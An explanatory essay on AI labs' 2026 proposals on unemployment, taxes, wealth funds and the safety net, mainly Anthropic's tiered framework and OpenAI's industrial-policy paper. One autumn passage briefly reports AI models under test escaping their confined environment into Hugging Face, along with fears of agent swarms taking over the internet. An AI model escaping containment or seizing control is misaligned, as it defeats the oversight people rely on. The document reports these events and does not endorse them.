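# Should AI companies take positions on jobs, taxes and the safety net?

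## How AI companies came to speak about jobs, taxes and the safety net

The handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models are commonly called AI labs, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For years their leaders warned governments mainly about technical dangers, such as models that could help attackers break into computer systems or make biological weapons, or that could escape their makers' control. More recently, some of the same leaders have forecast mass unemployment and proposed changes to unemployment benefits, taxes and the ownership of wealth. People disagree about whether AI labs should take such positions.

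On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published two policy proposals, which it called "two sides of the same challenge" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that introduces them. The first would have outside testers examine powerful new models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse) and would let the government block a model that posed too much risk. The second set out what Washington should do if unemployment reached roughly 5%, roughly 10%, or an unprecedented level. Fortune (2026) reported that week that the latest rate was 4.3%.

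Somebody can want strict testing of AI models and have no opinion about unemployment insurance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay accompanying the documents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs and asked for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. But aircraft makers do not usually publish plans for railway workers who lose their jobs to air travel. The case for pairing AI regulation with jobs policy rests largely on a belief that AI will affect jobs differently from aircraft. Amodei thinks AI may substitute for human thinking in general, and faster than earlier machines replaced particular skills, so the loss of jobs could be large and lasting.

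Safety communications are what a lab or its leaders tell the public and governments about the dangers of AI and how to respond to them. Scope creep is the spread of those communications from technical dangers to economic and social policy. Critics use "scope creep" as a complaint, but the spread might turn out to be a mistake or a duty.

### The record since 2021

At OpenAI, the economics came early, not last as the word "creep" suggests. In March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT was released, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay under his own name, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) imagined housing, education and food getting cheaper at that speed once AI did most of the work. He expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero and wealth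 to collect in companies and land. He therefore proposed an annual tax on both that would fund payments of cash and shares to every adult citizen. He presented the plan as a conversation starter.

Amodei put jobs in the headlines in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. In the interview, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that the makers of a technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. He had spent that day on stage promoting the same technology. He acknowledged the contradiction but said that workers were still a little better off for a warning. He also floated a "token tax", in which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone paid to use a model and redistribute it.

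Amodei repeated the forecast on 26 January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026) observed that Amodei had been describing most of the dangers in it for years and that his remedies were more newsworthy. The remedies included a progressive tax, either general or aimed at AI companies' profits, and a call for employers to find new work for staff whose jobs AI disrupts.

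OpenAI then joined the debate as a company, publishing *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026. OpenAI's newsletter of the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists the paper's ideas. Eleven are about the economy, including a public wealth fund (a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens), and nine are about safety and accountability, including audits of the most advanced models. OpenAI covered both subjects in one paper two months before Anthropic did.

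Amodei's own message on jobs went back and forth in the meantime. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that he changed his narrative at a briefing for financial firms in New York on 5 May. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If AI does 90% of a job, he reasoned, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's day, and output multiplies. According to a summary of his statements in Fortune (2026), he was warning about jobs again a month later.

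In the June essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little until then. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements on developers while missing the real threat. Anthropic asked for disclosure instead, and supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, he became convinced that the most advanced models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks, and he concluded that it was time for binding rules.

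This explains the model-testing half of the package well, but the jobs half less well. Mythos was evidence about hacking, and nothing comparable had happened in the labor market, where unemployment was still low. Part of the answer is that the plan's most expensive measures wait until unemployment has risen. Anthropic (2026) also pointed to early American evidence that employment had grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Still, Amodei had wanted to see the risk from dangerous models before he recommended a detailed law, whereas Anthropic published detailed recommendations on jobs before seeing the risk there.

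Other AI companies have said more about safety rules than about jobs or income. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a proposal in July 2026 for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared it with the plans of Altman and Amodei and found five points of agreement, such as outside testing and American leadership, none of which concerned jobs or income. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, publicly praised Hassabis's proposal, which again put Microsoft on record about testing. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has talked about a "universal high income", meaning payments generous enough to make work optional, though mostly as a prediction.

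By the autumn, the main subject was again control of AI. OpenAI had disclosed that models being tested broke out of their confined environment and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei feared that swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, could take over the whole internet. He thought this could happen in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). In September OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*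 (2026).

Both companies returned to the theme on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress to give the government power to halt development temporarily. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

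A slowdown can have social as well as technical aims, however. In late July, Altman's reason for one was that society might need a chance to catch up. Similarly, in its June plan, Anthropic said that if AI displaced workers faster than the economy could absorb them, it would support rules to manage the pace, provided they bound every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would only lose its market to the others. More time would help both safety researchers and people looking for work, so when an executive asks for it, listeners cannot always tell which danger the executive has in mind.

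### Six forms of speech

"Taking a position" can mean several things, and a person might welcome one of them from an AI lab and object to another.

The simplest kind of statement is a warning, such as Amodei's forecast to Axios, which told people what might happen. In the same interview he went beyond a warning by mentioning a token tax. AI companies' statements on these subjects typically move just as easily from warnings to policy ideas.

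A lab can also publish data. Anthropic runs the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks which occupations and industries use AI, and for which tasks, based on records of how people use its Claude models. No government agency has those records. But they cover only one company's customers, and Anthropic concedes that they give an incomplete picture.

AI companies sometimes list policy options without choosing among them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page for its April paper, describes the company's ideas as early and exploratory and says they are not a final set of recommendations. Anthropic has likewise posted proposals from outside experts with a note that they do not necessarily represent its own positions. Audiences do not always notice such notes. Bloomberg Government's news report *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026)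 opens by calling the OpenAI paper "a set of policy recommendations".

A company becomes an advocate in the full sense when it endorses a policy. Anthropic became one in June 2026, when it named expanded unemployment insurance, temporary public payments to people who have lost their jobs, as its priority if unemployment reached 10%.

Lobbying goes further, because it presses lawmakers to pass a particular measure. In late November, while Congress was negotiating a defense bill that had to pass by the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both backed three proposals to tighten export controls on AI chips and related equipment, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic had earlier supported state laws on safety disclosure. It has been less specific about legislation on jobs. Amodei described the testing document of 10 June as a legislative proposal, but the jobs document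 as a policy framework.

Finally, a lab or its staff can give money or shares. Alongside the June plan, Anthropic committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies. Amodei has said that all of Anthropic's founders will give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees have pledged company shares worth billions of dollars to charity. A fund of that size helps determine which policies researchers test, and so which ones have supporting evidence when Congress looks for it, even though gifts look less like speech than the other methods do.

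### From what AI can do to what government should do

Between a fact about an AI model and a proposal about taxes lie several questions, and different experts study each of them:

1. What will AI be able to do, and when?
2. How fast will firms adopt it?
3. What will that do to employment and wages?
4. Who will gain, and who will lose?
5. What should government do about it?

In 2022, Sam Altman discussed his tax essay at a seminar with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Altman told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, since they might be better than average, but said that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad" (transcript in GovAI, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022).

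Machine-learning researchers and the specialists who test models are the experts on what AI can do. The labs have an advantage here because they see their own models before anyone else does and know what they plan to train next.

The experts on adoption are economists who study how technologies spread, management scholars, and the statisticians who survey businesses. A firm may leave a capable model unused because its records are in disorder, because the law requires a human signature, or because nobody has redesigned the work around it. Kahn reported in January 2026 that Claude had written almost all of one Anthropic product, while in most other businesses AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code. A lab watches its own customers closely but knows less about firms that have not bought its products.

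Labor economists study employment and wages, and the answer does not follow from the first two. Suppose AI lets each worker in some trade produce twice as much. The trade keeps all its workers if customers buy twice as much at the new lower price, but loses a quarter of its jobs if they buy only 50% more. Speed also matters. Gale gave the example of driverless cars, which would put every driver out of work at once if they arrived overnight, whereas over many years drivers would retire or move to other work. Economists' models give widely different results here. Anthropic's framework cites Daron Acemoglu's work for modest productivity growth, and work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh for scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse.

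Economists who study inequality and public finance examine who gains and who loses. Total income can rise while most people become poorer, if the gains go to owners and most people own little. Altman told the seminar that roughly half the country owned no shares or land, which was why he wanted to make everybody an owner.

For the last question, the relevant experts are tax economists, scholars of public administration and people who have run benefit programs. Gale, for example, rejected a tax on robots, an idea he attributed to Bill Gates, because he could not say what counts as a robot when washing machines and personal computers also save labor. He liked the spirit of Altman's wealth tax but warned that owners would move their money into whatever it left out, such as gold, art or yachts. Knowledge of neural networks would not suggest either objection. No one is an expert on how much inequality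 a country should accept, or how much growth it should give up to reduce it, so those decisions belong to voters and the people they elect.

Uncertainty grows with each question. A forecaster who is 80% confident of the answer to each of the first four, given that the earlier answers are right, should be only about 41% confident in all four together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Amodei's May 2025 forecast answered the first three questions in a single sentence. For it to be right, AI must be able to do the work, firms must adopt it within five years, and displaced workers must not find other jobs fast enough. Someone who knows a great deal about what AI can do could still be badly wrong about the overall effect.

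Some policies depend on much less of the chain than others. Better official statistics on AI and work, and unemployment offices that can process claims quickly, are worth having under almost any answer to the first four questions. The AI-based case for a permanent basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a work requirement, depends on capable models, wide adoption, a lasting fall in the demand for labor, and gains that flow mostly to a few.

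## What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's plan for jobs, the Economic Policy Framework, follows roughly that order, and Anthropic gives the least support to the measures that come last. The plan covers only the United States. Anthropic says it designed its recommendations for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, a shorter horizon than Amodei's forecast of one to five years.

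Anthropic also proposes some groundwork for all three levels of unemployment. It wants more money for the government's statistical agencies, and a requirement that AI labs and other firms, itself included, report how they deploy AI and what happens to workers. Of all the proposals in the document, this requirement draws most directly on what a lab knows and others do not. Anthropic also wants a small government unit to track AI's effects on the economy industry by industry and warn when a policy response is due. Finally, it wants states to replace the old computer systems that run unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many of these systems could not handle the number of claims, took months to put emergency extensions into effect and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

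Anthropic uses the unemployment rate to judge which level the country has reached, because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. But the rate can fall without anyone finding work, because statisticians generally count people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for one. Suppose the labor force is 170 million and 17 million of them have no job, a rate of 10%. If 3 million of the 17 million give up looking, they drop out of both figures, and the rate falls to 8.4% (14 million out of 167 million). A benefit that depended on the 10% figure could end while the job market was getting worse. Anthropic therefore asks governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income too, though it does not say what should happen when those measures and the unemployment rate point to different levels.

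### About 5% unemployment

The first level is close to where the country stood when the plan came out. Anthropic's main proposal here is to expand capital accounts, which are investment accounts owned by individuals. The federal government has already begun putting money into such accounts for children at birth, called Trump accounts. Anthropic would make them permanent and extend them first to young adults starting work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then in stages to all working-age adults. Owners could use the money to retrain, move or pay for a credential. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic would also allow shares in AI companies, so that account holders gain directly if those companies do well.

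Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. A $1,000 deposit growing at 6% a year becomes about $1,340 after five years, roughly a week's pay for a typical full-time worker, and about $2,850 after 18 years. Anthropic puts the accounts in the first tier anyway, because money invested before the disruption has longer to grow.

Wage insurance would help sooner. When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, the government makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Anthropic wants a cap on the payments but does not give a figure. The nearest guide is the wage insurance that the United States ran under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Under its last rules, it paid workers aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new wages, for up to two years and up to $10,000 in total, if the new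 job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

If a 55-year-old worker's pay falls from $48,000 to $36,000, wage insurance covers half the $12,000 gap. That is $6,000 a year, or $500 a month, and it raises the worker's first-year income to $42,000. Payments stop after 20 months, when they reach the $10,000 cap, so the worker recovers about 42% of the $24,000 lost over two years.

People losing their jobs now cannot claim even this, because Congress let the program lapse in 2022. The think tank Searchlight Institute calls it "now-defunct" in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. The old rules would also suit AI job losses badly. Amodei's warning was about entry-level office jobs, and a 24-year-old analyst would be too young to qualify. A 55-year-old manager who went from $120,000 to $70,000 would get nothing, because the new salary is above $50,000. Covering the workers Anthropic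 is worried about would require different age and salary limits and would cost more.

Anthropic cites a 2024 study by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, who found that the American wage insurance scheme got people back to work quickly enough to pay for itself, through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. It also cites studies from Canada and Germany with less encouraging results. The American result may not carry over to AI, because that scheme was for workers who lost jobs to imports, which hit particular factories and leave many other employers hiring. Wage insurance helps only people who can find a lower-paid job, and there would be fewer such jobs if AI weakened demand in many occupations at once.

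Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for employers that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles. It cites research that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock, and other research that they can prop up unproductive firms. It warns of fraud, giving a pandemic relief program as an example. Tax offices also cannot observe the layoffs a company would otherwise have made, so some of the credit would go to firms that never planned any.

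Occupational licensing reform has the least to do with AI, and the case for it would be the same without AI. About 24% of American workers hold a license or certification, and Anthropic wants federal money for states that recognize licenses from elsewhere or shorten the path to getting one. Licensing reform is also the only measure in this group for which all the evidence Anthropic cites is consistent, showing that licensing rules reduce employment and raise prices without a matching benefit. Anthropic admits that traditional government training programs have a mixed record, and prefers short courses connected to particular employers and industries. It reports modest effects for platforms that match workers to jobs.

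### About 10% unemployment

At 10%, the emphasis moves from preparation to income support. The priority is expanded unemployment insurance, the best-tested idea in the plan. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 the federal Extended Benefits program has added weeks in states with high unemployment, but it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states. It cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage job searches and helped families keep up essential spending.

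Both of those slumps ended, and hiring recovered. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the fall proved permanent, because they would make income depend more on employment when policy might need to make it depend less.

Unemployment insurance also misses people who have never had a job, which matters if AI eliminates entry-level work. Anthropic would cover them with what it calls basic needs relief, monthly payments to displaced workers who have used up their benefits and to new entrants who can document a long, unsuccessful job search. People who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, teaching or elder care, would receive more. Anthropic lists this among its additional measures, but it would be a bigger political step than extending an existing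 benefit because it would pay people with no work record. The supporting evidence is that household spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits run out and that other programs fill only part of the gap. This shows a need for help but doesn't settle how the payment should be designed.

Workers in industries that AI hits hard could also get longer income support, subsidized retraining and money to relocate. Anthropic reports that counseling and job-search help raise earnings modestly.

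At this level, Anthropic would also accept industry-wide rules on the pace of displacement. Drawing on economic theory, particularly work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, it argues that if a technology causes great disruption and the government has only clumsy tools for compensating those who lose, it may be better to steer the technology or introduce it in stages. Anthropic gives no design for such rules. A regulator would have to judge the use of an AI system by its effect on payrolls, whereas the testers in Anthropic's other proposal would judge a model by whether it helps people hack banks or make pathogens. The rules would restrict the sale or use of AI more directly than any other measure in the jobs plan.

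### Unemployment beyond historical peaks

Anthropic defines its third level as unemployment above historical peaks but gives no number. The highest monthly rate since modern records began in 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, and economists estimate that the rate reached about 25% in 1933. Readers therefore cannot tell which set of measures should apply across a wide range of rates above 10%.

Anthropic's first step would be to expand existing programs, with unemployment benefits that last longer, more generous wage insurance and looser conditions for basic needs relief. Unemployment insurance pays in proportion to past wages, usually up to a state maximum, so a former lawyer receives more than a former cleaner. Anthropic thinks this is hard to defend once people have been out of work for years, and it would move everyone toward a common floor. A long-lasting payment at the same rate for everyone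 is close to a basic income, and Anthropic describes the floor as a natural route to the more radical mechanisms.

Governments usually borrow to support incomes in a recession because tax revenue recovers afterwards. Borrowing makes less sense if the jobs never return. The United States also taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, so if profits grow at the expense of wages, the government collects a shrinking share of a growing economy while its spending on income support rises.

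Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for raising the money and sharing it out, but it lists candidates. The possible revenue sources are higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use (which might be based on computing power, revenue or tokens, the units of text that models process) and a tax on the digital sector. The possible ways to distribute the money are universal basic income, wealth funds that own stakes in AI, part-ownership for workers in AI enterprises and much larger capital accounts.

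The tax on the digital sector comes from the economist Ioana Marinescu. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu 2025) proposes running two safety nets together, because nobody knows how widespread job losses will be. One would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would pay everyone a small sum from the digital tax, and the government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. This is a practical answer to the uncertainty, since expanding a working payment system is easier than starting one from scratch.

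Amodei went somewhat further under his own name. In the essay that accompanied the plan, quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he wrote that if AI caused large and permanent losses of work, it would "likely be necessary" to give long-term income support to a significant part of the labor force. He suggested that taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income. The company declined to make even a conditional statement like this about particular taxes.

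Others have already treated listing an option as proposing it. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, says Anthropic "proposed" national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and links to a list of policy options that Anthropic published before its plan.

Another idea at this level is public spending on care, teaching and similar work that may resist automation. Anthropic argues that these fields are short of staff and that the spending would keep paid work available to people who want it. It admits that the second argument rests on a value judgment, that work gives people something income alone does not, but says the case for the spending does not depend on that judgment. It also says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of any future taxes, without naming an amount.

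### OpenAI's slate of ideas

OpenAI's 13-page *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, had already proposed some of the measures that Anthropic lists only for the worst case, including a wealth fund and higher taxes on capital. The paper is bolder in scope than Anthropic's proposals but commits to less. It mostly describes what policymakers could do, whereas Anthropic says what should happen at a given level of unemployment, at least for the first two levels.

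OpenAI's largest proposal is a public wealth fund that would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The fund is a response to the uneven ownership that Altman described in 2022. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the top 10% own 93% of all equities. As The Decoder noted, OpenAI acknowledged a risk that the gains would concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI".

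OpenAI did not settle the most contentious part of its proposal, where the fund's money would come from. It wrote that policymakers and AI companies should work that out together. In his 2021 essay, Altman had proposed that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year.

OpenAI suggested relying more on tax revenue from capital gains at the top and corporate income, and perhaps from unusually lasting AI profits. It also raised the possibility of "taxes related to automated labor", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's reason, quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, is that AI could erode the tax base that funds Social Security, Medicaid, food assistance and housing aid.

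An employee earning $60,000 and their employer together pay $9,180 a year in payroll taxes (15.3%), most of which goes to Social Security and the rest to Medicare. If the employer replaces the employee with software, the government no longer collects that $9,180. The company may make more profit, but the tax on that profit goes into the general budget rather than to Social Security. Medicaid and food assistance draw on the general budget, but that budget also depends heavily on income tax from wages.

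OpenAI gave no corporate tax rate, which Lichtenberg (2026) called diplomatic in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*. A month earlier, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had proposed taxing capital gains at the same rate as wages and using the proceeds to exempt everyone earning less than $100,000 from federal income tax. His proposal is specific enough for people to argue about whether the sums add up, while OpenAI's has no sums to check.

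Besides Gale's question of what counts as a robot, a tax on automated labor has another problem: it could discourage investment, depending on its design. Researchers at Brookings distinguish two kinds. A tax on services that robots provide to consumers, such as automated delivery, works like a sales tax and leaves businesses free to invest. A tax on owning or operating the machines discourages investment in them. OpenAI argued that taxes on automation could fill the revenue gap without slowing the adoption of AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. If the Brookings researchers are right, that is plausible for a tax on services but doubtful for a tax on machines. Anthropic lists a levy on AI use, which could work like either kind of tax, depending on whether the buyer was a household or a business.

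OpenAI's safety-net proposal resembles Anthropic's tiers but is more automatic. The government would track unemployment and signs of displacement in particular regions and industries, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. When the figures crossed preset limits, income support, wage insurance and cash payments would expand without a new law, and they would shrink again as the figures recovered, according to Cabili (2026), in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*. This would let Congress decide once, in calm conditions, instead of improvising in a crisis. OpenAI calls these expansions temporary, but if displacement turned out to be permanent, the figures would never recover, and the program Congress had approved as temporary would become a lasting one.

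Searchlight objects to aid for displacement in particular industries, and the objection applies equally to Anthropic's support for hard-hit sectors. Trade Adjustment Assistance required workers to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and Searchlight thinks such conditions kept help from people who needed it. Tracing a lost job to AI would be even harder. An accountant may lose work because a rival firm uses AI, because the client moved away, or for both reasons. Searchlight proposes expanding unemployment and re-employment programs for everyone who is out of work.

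OpenAI suggested that government encourage employers and unions to run trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, which TechRadar covered under the headline *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. Employers could then adopt the shorter week permanently or let staff bank the saved time as paid leave. Paying the same for 32 hours as for 40 is a 25% raise per hour, so a firm would need each hour of work to produce 25% more to keep its weekly output and labor cost per unit unchanged. AI might make that possible in some offices, but it would be harder in a nursing home, where much of the job is being present.

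Like Anthropic, OpenAI also wants incentives for firms that retain and retrain workers, which it would model on the research and development tax credit. It suggests that governments treat access to AI, which is OpenAI's own product, as a basic entitlement like literacy or electricity, with prices that hourly workers can afford.

OpenAI asked outsiders to test the ideas in its April paper. In August, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, totaling $1 million in cash, or about $71,000 each on average, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Anthropic's research fund is 200 times the size of the cash portion. Some of OpenAI's grants address weak points in the April paper. The Tax Foundation will study how AI changes the balance between revenue from wages and revenue from capital. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood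 insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, so workers don't have to prove that AI took their particular jobs. Results are due in 2027.

### A public share in the AI companies

Altman has since suggested a way to fill the fund. On 2 July 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had offered the federal government 5% of the company. The government would pay no cash and hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle. Altman wanted the other leading labs to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and that the shares might go into Trump accounts. Putting them there would be close to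 what Anthropic had proposed for capital accounts three weeks earlier.

By then Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had asked for ten times as much. On 1 June he told the Senate he wanted a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies rather than on their profits, Thomson Reuters reported. The bill followed on 18 June. Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public, according to Fortune (2026), and the two men have since discussed how their plans overlap.

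Sanders's tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI and related infrastructure, and they would pay it in shares within 90 days. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that the first annual payment would be more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

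Altman's figure is much smaller when divided among Americans. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, so 5% is $42.6 billion, or a single payment of $125 to each of about 340 million people. A fund meant to last pays out only a small part of its value each year, and at 4% the payment would be $5 a year. The $7 trillion fund comes to about $20,600 each, which would pay about $820 a year at 4%. At the 5% in Sanders's bill, it would pay about $1,030, which matches his office's estimate.

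The comparison is lopsided because it sets one company against an industry. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that Altman's plan would raise about $800 billion if Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all took part. OpenAI's own value may also have changed since March. By early October it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in a new funding round, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

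| Public stake | Date of valuation | Value of stake | Per American, once | Per American, yearly at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | March 2026 | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion (target) | About October 2026 | $70 billion | $206 | $8 |
| 5% of six companies (Hill and Menke) | Second half of 2026 | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies (Sanders) | June 2026 | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

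Even the largest of these yearly sums, $820, equals about a week and a half of full-time work at $15 an hour, so it would not replace a wage. The fund would own shares so that it could grow with AI companies, but it could also shrink.

Sanders's fund could also struggle to find cash for its yearly payments. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and he acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Without dividends, the fund would have nothing to pay out, even if its shares were worth trillions. Altman's plan has the opposite problem, according to Hill and Menke, who describe it as a fund that the government would gradually spend. They calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year, while the rest grew by 10% annually, would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and leave the fund empty.

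The income from AI shares also might not reach people whom AI had harmed. The federal government already owns shares in private companies, and the income from them goes to the government without being set aside for a particular use. An analysis in Fortune (2026) found no existing rule or program that would direct income from AI shares to people who had lost jobs or pay, so Congress would have to create one.

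Ownership would also affect how AI is regulated, as Sanders intends. A seven-member commission, including an expert in AI safety and a representative of labor, would use the fund's votes to block company decisions it thought harmful, including those that could cause widespread job losses. The stake Altman has offered the government might have the opposite effect. Axios noted that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to restrict the release of the company's models. The offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of one of those models, GPT-5.6. President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, modeled on the government's 9.9% holding in the chipmaker Intel, which came with no seat on the board.

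## The case for speaking out on economic policy

An AI company needs a reason to tell Congress how to insure workers or distribute wealth. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, and some people outside both companies, have given several. Most of these are better reasons to issue warnings or publish data than to endorse a particular tax or benefit.

### What only the labs can see

Labs know some things that nobody else does. Anthropic advertises that the Anthropic Institute, its research group on how AI affects society, has access to information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". This includes unreleased models, records of what customers do with the released ones, and changes in the company's own offices. In the Institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) reported early evidence that jobs such as software engineering were changing radically. The company has long held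 that safety researchers need close contact with the most advanced models, and it now says the same about research on the economy.

AI companies' early knowledge of what their models can do could be very useful to others. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January that can do most of a junior paralegal's work, and puts it on sale in June. If the lab speaks up at once, law firms, colleges and unemployment offices get five months to prepare, which no one else could have given them.

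But the labs have not learned from early access to their models what will happen to jobs. In the last week of May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI might displace human labor on a very large scale. The same week, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. He had expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. Both companies had seen models that the public had not. They disagreed about how employers would respond, which a lab cannot learn by testing a model.

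Amodei conceded in his June essay that governments have kinds of data that Anthropic lacks. A lab may see that analysts at a bank use Claude to draft reports, but it cannot see whether the bank hired fewer analysts the next year. The payroll records that employers file with state unemployment offices would show that. Once the lab publishes its usage data, any labor economist can try to combine the two. A lab's private knowledge is therefore a strong reason to publish data and a good reason to warn people about what the next models can do. It is a much weaker reason to recommend policies, except on what the government should measure.

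### A duty to warn

A manufacturer that learns its product is dangerous should tell the people it may hurt. Amodei applied this principle to jobs in 2025, saying that the producers of AI owed the public honesty. If anything, the duty is stronger for AI than for a faulty car, because many of the people at risk never bought the product. Some critics accuse him of hype. Axios reported his reply that they should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right.

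That reply does not settle how sure a lab must be before it speaks. Needless warnings hurt people too, such as a student who gives up accounting because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. So a duty to warn ought to include saying how likely the predicted harm is. Amodei's forecast to Axios gave ranges for the timing and the unemployment rate, but no probability. In June 2026 he wrote only that there was a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss. He has admitted that he will not always be right, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

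Olah (2026) said at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 that if AI displaced workers on a very large scale, supporting them would be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". His speech, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, was part of the presentation of the Pope's encyclical, a letter of papal teaching, on AI. He thought an even harder problem was that a handful of wealthy nations develop AI and there is no mechanism for sharing the gains with the rest. The companies' duty extends to anyone AI harms, so a call-center worker in Manila has as good a claim to their support as one in Ohio. But Anthropic's jobs plan covers only the United States. OpenAI's April paper also deals mostly with the United States, although The Decoder noted that OpenAI wanted the solutions to be global in the end.

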